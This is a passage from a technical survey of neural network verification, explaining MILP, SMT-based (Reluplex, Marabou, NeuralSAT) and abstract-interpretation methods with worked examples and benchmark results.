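3. Otherwise, maximise and minimise the weighted input with linear programs that use the triangle relaxation of the earlier layers.
4. Add a binary variable only if the phase is still uncertain.

Suppose the example network had another neuron after the first two, with weighted input 3.5 − h1 − h2. Interval arithmetic allows h1 + h2 to reach 4, so the lower bound is −0.5 and the neuron seems unstable. The linear program limits the sum to 3, which raises the lower bound to 0.5 and shows that the neuron is always active.

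MIPVerify also drops any label whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another label. Finally, it uses separate values for l and u, whereas the earlier encodings by Lomuscio and Maganti and by Cheng and colleagues used the same M in both directions. For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, a common M of 3 doubles the height of the relaxation at z = 0, from 0.75 to 1.5.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much each of these choices matters within MIPVerify, using a network with 4,804 ReLUs. The full method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. Skipping interval arithmetic and using linear programs from the start raised this to 7.8 seconds. Computing the bounds over all valid images, instead of only those near the given one, raised it to 58 seconds. Using a common M raised it to 4,598 seconds. These results allow only an indirect comparison with the earlier tools, whose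 code was not public.

The main experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The goal was to find each network's adversarial error, the share of test images that the network mislabels under some allowed change, including no change. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of images with a known counterexample is a lower limit on the adversarial error, and the share not proved safe is an upper limit, called the certified error. The two limits are equal when the solver settles every image. In the table, "bound-trained" networks were trained to minimise a provable upper bound on their worst-case loss, and "attack-trained" networks were trained on images altered to fool them.

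| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Time per image (s) | Adversarial error | Best earlier upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, bound-trained | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| MNIST, same architecture, attack-trained | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 | 4.21–7.21% | none |
| MNIST, larger convolutional, bound-trained | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, attack-trained | 400 | 55 | 3.7 | 9.74% | 15.41% |
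| MNIST, one hidden layer, bound-trained | 500 | 298 | 312.4 | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% |
| CIFAR-10, residual network, bound-trained | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15.2 | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but the one with more unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long to verify. The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of verification time. MIPVerify reached its time limit of 1,200 seconds on about 16% of images for the network with 500 ReLUs, but on only 0.31% for the one with 107,496.

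The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain how hard a network is to verify either. The residual network had the most, yet for at least 90% of images its search explored no more than one node of the branch-and-bound tree, which means solving at most one linear program. MIPVerify could rule out about seven of the residual network's ten labels before the main search, but none for the 500-ReLU network. The result reflects the residual network's training more than the solver's capability, because this network misclassifies 73% of the test images even when they are unperturbed.

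The exact answers also showed that testing can miss errors. On a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, a strong gradient-based attack found errors for 39% of images, but errors existed for 49%.

Setting a network's small weights to zero can make it much easier to verify. In the 500-ReLU network, Tjeng and colleagues did this to the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's. The ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the certified error from 31% to 18%.

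Tjeng and colleagues also reported that MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest input change that makes a network misclassify. They took Reluplex's times from another paper, so the ratio is approximate.

### Where the method stops scaling

A MILP solver performs poorly when a query has hundreds of unstable neurons and the relaxation is too loose to close most branches early. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) tested a full MILP encoding on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, not trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, the solver proved robustness for 40% of images and took 6,100 seconds on average. Attacks had found counterexamples or errors for another 10%, leaving half of the images undecided.

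α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier based on specialised branch and bound, also proved 40%, but in about a sixth of the time. On the 107,496-ReLU residual network from Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, it took only 2 seconds per image and left none undecided.

The usual remedy is to reduce the MILP solver's work. Liao and colleagues first run α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images. For the rest, they solve many small MILPs, each bounding one neuron, with binary variables for only a few important ReLUs and triangle relaxations for the others. They choose the important ReLUs by solving a linear program and using its solution to estimate how much encoding each ReLU exactly would improve the bound. On six hard networks, the largest with 16,634 ReLUs, this reduced the share of undecided images from 20–58% to 8–15%.

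### What MILP solvers do in current tools

Leading verifiers no longer rely on a MILP encoding alone, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes. They mostly use bound propagation, which computes the bounds l and u quickly on graphics processors, and specialised branch and bound. They still call a MILP solver for specific tasks.

Some verifiers use MILP to solve small queries outright. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a MILP encoding for smaller networks, with bounds from its own propagation method. The runner-up, Vibecheck, also includes MILP solving, and a third entrant, Bright, can pass individual subproblems to a MILP solver during its search.

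Tighter bounds still help in these cases, but they take time to compute. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) compared several ways of computing bounds before a final MILP solve. When time was short, fast propagation methods led to more proofs than slower methods that gave tighter bounds.

A verifier can also use a MILP solver to determine the phases of selected neurons. The method in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) tightens neuron bounds in parallel, choosing neurons with a bound close to zero because a slight improvement may make them stable.

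Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed that a general MILP solver could quickly settle some queries on which the best specialised verifiers timed out, sometimes without branching. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, they therefore switched off branching in the solver, used it only to produce cutting planes, and passed these to a bound-propagation verifier running alongside it. The combination solved every query in one standard benchmark, in under 5 seconds on average, and solved twice as many queries in a harder benchmark as the previous year's competition winner. The method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives the cutting planes from the verifier's own branch and bound instead.

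## SMT solvers that split ReLU cases on demand

A general MILP solver treats the phases of a network's neurons like any other yes-or-no choices. In 2017, two groups instead built dedicated solvers for networks with ReLUs, using ideas from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver combines a SAT solver, which picks true-or-false values for the logical parts of a formula, with a theory solver, which checks whether the resulting arithmetic constraints can all hold together. If each ReLU enters the formula as "active or inactive", the SAT solver may have to try every combination of phases. Katz and colleagues avoided much of this work in Reluplex (short for "ReLU with Simplex") by choosing a phase only when the search gets stuck without it.

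### The simplex method

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex can maximise an objective, but Reluplex uses only the first stage of simplex, which looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and stay within each variable's lower and upper limits.

The equations form the tableau. Each row expresses one "basic" variable in terms of the "non-basic" ones. For the example network, with h1 and h2 as the outputs of the two neurons, the starting tableau can be:

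- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- y = h1 + h2

Here z1, z2 and y are basic, and x1, x2, h1 and h2 are non-basic.

Every variable starts at 0, which satisfies all the equations but may put some variables outside their limits. Simplex corrects these one at a time while keeping the equations true. It can change a non-basic variable directly and recalculate the basic ones. To change a basic variable, it first pivots, swapping that variable with a non-basic one from the same row. For example, solving the last row for h1 gives h1 = y − h2. Now y is non-basic, and raising it by 1 raises h1 by 1. The solver also substitutes the new expression for h1 into any other row that contains it.

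A pivot helps only if the non-basic variable has room to move in the right direction. If no variable in the row has room, the constraints contradict each other. Yang and colleagues state this test using the limits alone. For a row

b = c1·v1 + … + cn·vn,

take the upper limit of each v with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of each v with a negative one. This gives the largest possible value of the right-hand side. If it is less than the lower limit of b, the row proves unsat. The row also proves unsat if the smallest possible value of the right-hand side is greater than the upper limit of b.

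When a row does not prove unsatisfiability, the same calculation may still tighten the bounds on b. Reluplex does this constantly, because a tighter bound can fix a neuron's phase and remove the need to split it.

### Repairing ReLUs before splitting them

A tableau cannot express h = max(0, z), so Reluplex stores each ReLU separately as a pair (z, h). During the search, a pair may be "broken", meaning h differs from max(0, z). Reluplex repairs it by setting either h to max(0, z) or z to h, pivoting first if necessary. It corrects variables outside their limits before it repairs broken pairs.

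Suppose the query on the example network is whether any input in the square gives y ≥ 1.5. One possible run takes four steps:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Raise y, using h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | Pair 1 is broken |
| Raise z1 to match h1, using x1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1; pair 2 is broken |
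| Lower x1 to 1, using x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Pair 2 is broken |
| Lower z2 to match h2, using x1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | None |

The answer is sat, with the input (0.75, 0.75), and the solver has not split a single neuron.

Repairing one pair can break another. In the last step, the solver could have repaired pair 2 by raising h2 to 0.5 instead. To keep y at 1.5, h1 would have dropped to 1, breaking pair 1. Lowering z1 to 1 would have repaired pair 1 but raised z2 to 1, breaking pair 2 again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits the neuron when the count reaches a threshold, which Katz and colleagues set at five after experimentation. Since there are finitely many neurons to split, the search always ends.

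If a branch is impossible, Reluplex goes back to the split that caused the contradiction, which need not be the latest one. For instance, after eight nested splits it may find two conflicting limits that follow from the fifth, and it can then undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once.

### The example query as a case tree

If the query is whether y can reach 2.5, no repair can succeed, because the true maximum is 2. The solver has to split, and three leaves are enough to prove the query unsatisfiable. The cases below, with bounds from the triangle relaxation, are the same as in the MILP solver's branch and bound.

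| Case | Largest y allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No phases fixed | 3 | split neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | 2 | unsat: y = h1 + h2, with h1 = 0 and h2 ≤ 2 |
| Neuron 1 active | 3 | split neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 active | 2 | unsat: y = 2·x1, with x1 ≤ 1 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 2 | unsat: y = h1 + h2, with h1 ≤ 2 and h2 = 0 |

In each leaf, a single row shows that y cannot reach its lower limit of 2.5. The row y = 2·x1 comes from replacing h1 and h2 with z1 and z2, which is valid once both neurons are active.

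*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) points out that Reluplex itself uses a looser relaxation than the triangle. With only the separate limits h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2, the two bounds of 3 in the table become 4. The tree stays the same here, but in a larger network looser bounds can lead to many more splits.

### Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks

The ten ACAS Xu rules took widely different times to check. For rules that cover several networks, this table gives the total time, the total number of splits, and the maximum depth of nested splits averaged over the networks.

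| Rule | Answer | Time | Splits | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | unsat on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 109.6 hours (for the 41) | 1,522,384 | 47 |
| φ2 | unsat on 1 network | 8 minutes | 88,388 | 55 |
| φ2 | sat on 35 networks | 22.9 hours | 284,515 | 44 |
| φ3 | unsat on 42 networks | 7.8 hours | 52,080 | 22 |
| φ4 | unsat on 42 networks | 3.5 hours | 23,940 | 21 |
| φ5 | unsat on 1 network | 5.4 hours | 58,914 | 46 |
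| φ6 | unsat on 1 network | 50.1 hours | 548,496 | 50 |
| φ7 | timeout on 1 network | – | – | – |
| φ8 | sat on 1 network | 11.1 hours | 116,697 | 69 |
| φ9 | unsat on 1 network | 27.7 hours | 227,002 | 48 |
| φ10 | unsat on 1 network | 5.5 hours | 88,520 | 49 |

The search never came close to splitting all 300 neurons. For φ3, it made about 1,240 splits per network at a typical maximum depth of 22, whereas a full tree of that depth would have about four million. Proving φ3 took 11 minutes per network on average, but a single proof for other rules could take more than a day.

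Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easier queries, each requiring one output to reach a given value. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. With a four-hour limit, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, those five were the queries on which it could not avoid splitting. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison does not cover proofs that no solution exists.

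Gurobi's poor result was probably due more to the encoding than to the solver. In Ehlers's experiments on other networks, Gurobi was also too slow to be practical at first. When Ehlers added the triangle constraints with tightened bounds, Gurobi became slightly faster than Ehlers's dedicated solver in most cases.

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which makes it faster but less reliable. Every 5,000 pivots, it measures the accumulated rounding error, and if this exceeds 10^−6, it rebuilds the current tableau from the original one. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this safeguard does not guarantee soundness.

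### From Reluplex to Marabou 2.0

Marabou began in 2019 as a new implementation of the Reluplex algorithm. By 2020 it also used bound propagation and could solve parts of a query in parallel. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* describes a set-up in which Marabou first divides the query into one part per processor. If a part exceeds its time limit, Marabou divides it into four and gives each piece a limit 1.5 times as long.

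*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) overhauls the search. One change reduces the computation needed for each split. To make a neuron active, a solver has to enforce h = z, and adding this equation mid-search means recalculating the whole tableau. Marabou 2.0 avoids this by including a variable s = h − z from the start, with a lower limit of 0. Setting the upper limit of s to 0 makes the neuron active, and setting the upper limit of h to 0 makes it inactive. A split therefore changes only a limit, which the solver can easily restore when it backtracks. This reduced the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

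Marabou 2.0 also replaces Reluplex's one-at-a-time repairs with DeepSoI, which adds up the current values' violations of all the ReLUs and tries to bring the total down to 0 through a partly random search. DeepSoI measures the violation of a single ReLU as the smaller of h and s, since both are at least 0 and the ReLU is satisfied exactly when one of them is 0. Reluplex can cycle because it repairs each ReLU without regard to the others, whereas DeepSoI's total includes any violations that a change causes elsewhere. If DeepSoI fails, the solver splits the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total.

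Marabou 2.0's third major change is to repeat bound propagation at every node of the search tree and pass the tighter bounds directly to the solver. Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, using one processor core and a one-hour time limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for the early version.

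### Why learn from a failed branch?

In 2024, Marabou still lacked conflict-driven clause learning, which general SAT and SMT solvers had relied on for decades. When a branch fails, a solver that uses this technique works out which choices caused the failure and records a rule, or clause, that excludes that combination everywhere in the search.

A clause can save the solver from repeating work. Suppose the example network has a third neuron that does not affect y, and the solver splits it first when checking again whether y can reach 2.5. Ordinary branch and bound works through the three-leaf tree twice, once for each phase of neuron 3. With ten such neurons at the top of the tree, it could repeat the same three-leaf search 1,024 times.

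A solver with clause learning needs only three failures, however many irrelevant neurons it splits first:

- With neuron 1 inactive, y is at most 2 whatever the other neurons do. The clause is "neuron 1 is active".
- With neuron 2 inactive, y is also at most 2. The clause is "neuron 2 is active".
- With both active, y = 2·x1 is at most 2. The clause is "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive".

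These clauses contradict each other, so the answer is unsat. None of them involves neuron 3, so the solver never has to try its other phase.

The solver saves this work only if the clauses leave out neuron 3. The easiest clause to record excludes the whole path that led to the failure, such as "not (neuron 3 active and neuron 1 inactive)". That clause is correct, but it rules out nothing in the other half of the tree, where neuron 3 is inactive. Clause learning helps when the solver can find a short explanation for a failure without taking too long.

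### Planet

Ehlers's solver, Planet, combined a SAT solver with linear programming for this purpose. The SAT solver has a true-or-false variable for each phase. Before each split, Planet uses a linear program to check whether the phases chosen so far are possible, with triangle relaxations for the remaining neurons. If they are not, Planet looks for a short explanation by "elastic filtering":

1. Relax each chosen phase by a slack variable, which measures how far the solution violates it.
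2. Find the solution with the smallest total slack.
3. Enforce the phase with the largest slack strictly, and solve again.
4. Repeat until there is no solution. The strictly enforced phases form the conflict.

In the branch where neurons 1 and 3 are active and neuron 2 is inactive, reaching y = 2.5 requires h2 to be at least 0.5, because h1 cannot exceed 2. Only the phase of neuron 2 therefore needs slack. Once Planet enforces that phase strictly, no solution remains, so the clause is "neuron 2 is active".

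Planet can also learn from a linear program that has a solution. It minimises the sum of the outputs of all undecided ReLUs, and if the minimum is above 0, at least one of them must be active. In the original two-neuron query, h1 + h2 must be at least 2.5, so Planet can rule out the case with both neurons inactive before making any split. Planet also propagates bounds after every choice to find phases that follow from that choice, which takes far less time than solving a linear program.

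Unlike Reluplex, Planet supports max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image recognition. Ehlers tested it on a small digit-recognition network with max-pooling. For one image of a 3, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing the inner pixels by up to 8% could not make the network classify it as a 4. With changes of up to 12%, it timed out after four hours. Its output showed that it was learning long clauses, which rule out few combinations of cases and suggest that the failures had no simple cause.

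Planet also lacks a good way to choose which neuron to split. It leaves the choice to the SAT solver's general heuristics, which *DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) criticises for making too little use of the network's structure.

### NeuralSAT

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, combined clause learning with the fast bound propagation of later verifiers. DPLL(T) is the standard design for SMT solvers, where T stands for the theory, in this case linear arithmetic. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, first runs two attack algorithms that may find a counterexample quickly. If both fail, it searches as follows:

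1. Choose a neuron and a phase for it, preferring neurons whose phase should improve the output bounds most.
2. Apply the clauses. If a clause has only one possibility left, that possibility must be true. For example, "neuron 1 is active or neuron 2 is active" makes neuron 2 active once neuron 1 is inactive.
3. Use a linear program and bound propagation to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If the bounds settle the phase of another neuron, record that phase too.
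4. If there is a conflict, learn a clause and go back to an earlier choice. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The search returns unsat if a conflict remains with no choices left to undo, and sat if every neuron has a phase and the constraints still have a solution.

In step 4, NeuralSAT derives the new clause by tracing the conflict back through the clauses that led to it. Suppose it has already learned the following, where "not 1" means that neuron 1 is inactive:

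- A: not 1, or 2
- B: not 1, or 3, or 5
- C: not 2, or 4
- D: not 3, or not 4

The solver makes neuron 5 inactive at its third choice and neuron 1 active at its sixth. Clause A then makes neuron 2 active, C makes neuron 4 active, and B makes neuron 3 active, which contradicts D.

The solver starts from D and removes the implied phases one by one. Combining D with B removes neuron 3 and leaves "not 4, or not 1, or 5". Combining this with C replaces "not 4" with "not 2", and combining the result with A leaves

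not 1, or 5.

The solver now undoes the fourth and fifth choices, which had nothing to do with the conflict, and returns to the third, where neuron 5 became inactive. The new clause immediately makes neuron 1 inactive. From then on, whenever neuron 5 is inactive, the solver will skip the branch with neuron 1 active.

NeuralSAT also restarts the search if it has explored 300 branches or spent 50 seconds without an answer. It drops all its choices and tries a different order, but keeps the learned clauses.

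### How much does clause learning help?

Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 hard robustness queries for image-recognition networks with 9,000 to 49,000 neurons. All 60 properties were true. Within half an hour per query, NeuralSAT proved 58 of them with restarts and 38 without. The median number of choices fell by 9%. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of clause learning. Duong and colleagues argue that a restart without clauses would be little more than a new random seed. This is plausible, but a different splitting order might help by itself, which they did not test.

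They also point out that learned clauses in their largest network, which has 62,464 neurons, contained 16 phases on average, and that a clause of this length excludes 2^62,448 combinations. This figure is a poor measure of the time saved, because ordinary branch and bound excludes just as many combinations whenever it closes a branch after 16 splits. A clause saves additional work only if it leaves out some of the splits that led to it.

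Liu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because their tool DeepCDCL adds clause learning to Marabou. It settled 47 more unsat queries than Marabou and 2 more sat ones. DeepCDCL saves work by exploring fewer states, such as 17 instead of Marabou's 179 on one MNIST query. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of clause learning, because DeepCDCL also splits the input set and simplifies some of Marabou's data structures.

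The gains were smaller on the MNIST networks as a whole, where DeepCDCL settled 4 more unsat queries than Marabou but 6 fewer sat ones. Learned clauses help finish a proof by ruling out branches, but they are less useful for finding a counterexample, which may lie in a part of the tree that the solver has not reached. Liu and colleagues explain that DeepCDCL keeps searching a subtree that has no counterexample until it has proved the subtree unsatisfiable, while Marabou's parallel threads search a wider area of the tree.

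Finding short clauses can also take more time than it saves. Elastic filtering took so long that Liu and colleagues moved it to separate threads, which analyse failed branches while the main search continues. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated linear programs by extracting the explanation from the proof of unsatisfiability. In the last leaf of the case tree, the row y = h1 + h2 relies on two limits. The limit h1 ≤ 2 follows from the input square, and only h2 ≤ 0 comes from a split, so the clause is "neuron 2 is active", and no further search is needed. If a limit depends on earlier deductions, PICID traces those back in the same way.

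Solvers have fewer opportunities to benefit from clause learning on small networks. On the ACAS Xu queries, NeuralSAT proved 137 properties and the 2021 version of Marabou, which has no clause learning, proved 138. On three small digit-recognition networks, NeuralSAT proved 34 and Marabou proved 35. Duong and colleagues expected larger gains on larger networks, where the solver has time to learn useful clauses, but Marabou could not run on those networks, so they could not compare the two directly.

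Verifying large networks does not require clause learning either. α,β-CROWN, which does not use it, proved all 60 of the hard properties, two more than NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN had been tuned by its developers for each of the standard benchmarks, while NeuralSAT ran with one general configuration.

Since then, NeuralSAT's developers have improved the parts of the search around clause learning. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists new restart strategies, a parallel search and the neuron stabilisation method from *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*. NeuralSAT finished fourth in the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, while Marabou did not take part. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses from one query in later queries where they remain valid.

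## Abstract interpretation: bounding every output at once

MILP and SMT solvers search for a single counterexample, and may have to rule out many combinations of phases before returning unsat. Abstract interpretation handles the whole input set at once. The verifier encloses the set in a simple shape, such as a box. Then, layer by layer, it computes a new shape that contains every output the layer can produce from inputs in the previous shape. The final shape therefore contains every output the network can produce from that set. If the whole shape satisfies the property, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier can only return "unknown", because the network may never produce the outputs that violate the property.

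In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella used abstract interpretation to justify their use of boxes, but relied on a solver for the proof. AI2, a tool from 2018, proved properties by computing directly with such shapes. Its successors differ mainly in the shape they use, which determines how much information they keep about the relations between neurons.

### Intervals

The simplest shape is a box, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule for computing the limits of a weighted sum. The upper limit is the sum of the bias, each positive weight times the upper limit of its input, and each negative weight times the lower limit of its input. The lower limit is the same sum with the upper and lower input limits swapped. A ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

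In the example network, this puts y between 0 and 4. An output of 4 would require both neurons to output 2, but z1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and z2 only at (1, −1). The bound is this loose because the box does not record that raising x2 raises one weighted input and lowers the other.

Ma and colleagues work through a similar network with inputs x1 between 0 and 8 and x2 between −1 and 1. Its hidden neurons have weighted inputs x1 + 6·x2 and x1 − 6·x2, each with an upper limit of 14. The interval rule gives a lower limit of −1.8 for the output, which would require both neurons to reach 14 at once. The true minimum is −0.6.

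### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of these relations. Each neuron has an expression of the form

c + g1·e1 + g2·e2 + …,

where the e's are shared variables that range independently from −1 to 1. For the example's input square, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Weighted sums of such expressions have the same form, so an affine layer loses nothing: z1 = e1 + e2, z2 = e1 − e2, and z1 + z2 = 2·e1.

An unstable ReLU needs an approximation. DeepZ, another tool from 2018, encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u − l). The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation, and the lower line passes through the origin. A new variable records the position between the lines:

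h = λ·z + μ + μ·e_new, with μ = −λ·l/2.

For both neurons in the example, λ and μ are ½. This gives

- h1 = (e1 + e2)/2 + ½ + e3/2
- h2 = (e1 − e2)/2 + ½ + e4/2
- y = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2.

The e2 terms cancel, so y lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is tighter than the interval bound of 4, but the lower bound is looser because the parallel lines allow a ReLU to have a negative output, which intervals correctly exclude.

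### Two lines per neuron

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) also bound each neuron by two lines, but the lines need not be parallel. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the same as before. The lower bound is h ≥ α·z, which is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1 because α·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

To find an upper bound on an output, the verifier works backwards through the network:

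1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each h that has a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each h that has a negative coefficient by its lower line.
3. Replace each z by its formula in terms of the layer before, and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then evaluate the result at the best corner of the input box.

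This is back-substitution. For the example network, it gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound as the triangle relaxation.

The lines depend on the limits l and u for every neuron, so the verifier first runs the same procedure on each neuron of the earlier layers. The procedure uses no linear programs, yet it gives the same lower limit of 0.5 for the extra neuron in the MIPVerify example.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) places these methods in a single framework. DeepZ and two related tools, Fast-Lin and Neurify, require parallel lines, while CROWN and DeepPoly do not and got better results in robustness tests. The remaining choice is the slope α of the lower line. Most methods choose the two lines that enclose the smallest area, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation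 Functions* (2026). For a ReLU, this rule gives α = 1 if u is larger than −l, and α = 0 if it is smaller. In the example network u = −l, so every slope gives the same area and the rule does not determine α.

### Optimising the slope

The smallest area does not always give the best bound. Suppose the property for the example network is y ≥ x1, which is true on the whole square. With slope α for both lower lines, back-substitution gives

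y − x1 ≥ α·(z1 + z2) − x1 = (2α − 1)·x1.

With α = 0 the right-hand side is −x1, and with α = 1 it is x1. Either can be as low as −1, so neither slope proves the property. With α = ½ the right-hand side is 0, and the proof succeeds. (A zonotope also succeeds here, because its slope happens to be ½.)

α-CROWN finds such slopes automatically. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, describe its treatment of each layer in three steps. It computes limits for every weighted input, replaces the ReLUs by lines with adjustable slopes, and substitutes the result into the bound for the previous layer. It then adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The α,β-CROWN verifier does this by gradient ascent on a graphics processor, and tunes the bounds on intermediate neurons along with the final one. In the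 example, the bound is −|2α − 1| when both slopes are equal, and gradient ascent from either end leads to ½. Stopping early is harmless, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

The slopes do not affect the bound y ≤ 3. Both hidden neurons have positive coefficients in that bound, so the calculation uses only the upper lines.

### Star sets

A star set is a zonotope with extra constraints. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as the set of points

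x = c + a1·v1 + … + am·vm, where P·a ≤ q.

Here c is a centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the a's are coefficients that must satisfy the linear inequalities P·a ≤ q. In a zonotope, each coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. The additional inequalities let a star describe any bounded region with flat faces, but finding the largest value in that region requires solving a linear program.

Stars also allow exact analysis. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier splits the star into two, one with z ≥ 0 and h = z, and the other with z ≤ 0 and h = 0. On the example network, this produces one star for each of the four triangles of the input square and gives the exact maximum of 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5. If the property were y ≤ 1.5, the stars would give every counterexample: the inputs with x1 > 0.75 in the right triangle, x1 + x2 > 1.5 in the top one, and x1 − x2 > 1.5 in the bottom one.

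The number of stars can double at each unstable neuron, so the work of exact analysis can grow exponentially, as in any other enumeration of phases. An approximate analysis keeps a single star and adds one variable for each unstable neuron, constrained by the triangle relaxation. The verifiers NNV and nnenum combine exact and approximate analysis. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV in the 2026 competition first sampled inputs to look for a counterexample, then tried increasingly precise approximations, and used exact analysis only if these failed and the network was small enough.

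Stars can also represent uncertainty about a network's weights. Tumlin and colleagues let all the weights in one layer of a digit classifier vary by 0.2% of the layer's weight range, which corresponds to the rounding error of 8-bit storage. Their method proved for 69 of 100 images that the label would not change, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

### Why the approximations stop at 3

| Analysis of the example network | Bounds on y | Proves y ≤ 2.5? |
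|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | no |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | no |
| DeepPoly or CROWN, with α = 0 | 0 to 3 | no |
| Star set, approximate | 0 to 3 | no |
| Star set, exact | 0 to 2 | yes |

Chiu and colleagues distinguish two causes of loose bounds. A verifier may enclose the possible weighted inputs in too large a set, or it may choose poor lines for that set. They show that α-CROWN eliminates the second cause, because its best slopes would give the exact bound for the layer if the weighted inputs could take every combination of values in their box. The remaining looseness comes from the box including combinations that cannot occur.

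In the example, the box for (z1, z2) is the square from −2 to 2 in both directions. The pairs that actually occur form a diamond, |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, with half the area. A linear upper bound on h1 + h2 that holds on the whole box must be at least 4 at the corner (2, 2), even though that corner is outside the diamond, and at least 0 at (−2, −2). The point (1, 1) lies three quarters of the way from (−2, −2) to (2, 2), so the bound must be at least 3 there. The input (1, 0) produces (1, 1), so no choice of lines can bring the bound on y below 3.

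The box fits even worse when the inputs form a ball, as they do when the Euclidean size of a change is limited. In n dimensions, the corners of the box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is. Chiu and colleagues therefore keep the exact image of the ball under the weights, at least for the first layer, and choose lines that only have to hold on that image. On five image classifiers, this improved verified accuracy (the share of images classified correctly and proved robust) by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

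### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues studied how much verifiers could tighten their bounds by choosing better lines while still relaxing each neuron separately. For a ReLU, the tightest such relaxation is the triangle, so solving a linear program with all the triangles gives the best bound this approach can reach. Some verifiers instead solve a dual problem, which assigns a penalty weight to violating each constraint and gives a valid bound for any choice of weights. Salman and colleagues proved that these methods have the same limit, which they called a "convex relaxation barrier".

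To test whether the barrier matters in practice, they computed the best bound directly. This required solving linear programs to bound every hidden neuron as well as the output, and took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster with 1,000 nodes. They compared the results with a fast method published by Wong and Kolter in 2018, which amounts to back-substitution, and with MIPVerify's exact encoding, limited to an hour per image. The table shows their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

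| Training and allowed change per pixel | Ordinary error | Certified error, fast method | Certified error, best single-neuron relaxation | Certified error, MILP | Share of images with a known error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 2.05% | 35.11% | 26.41% | 13.48% | 10.16% |
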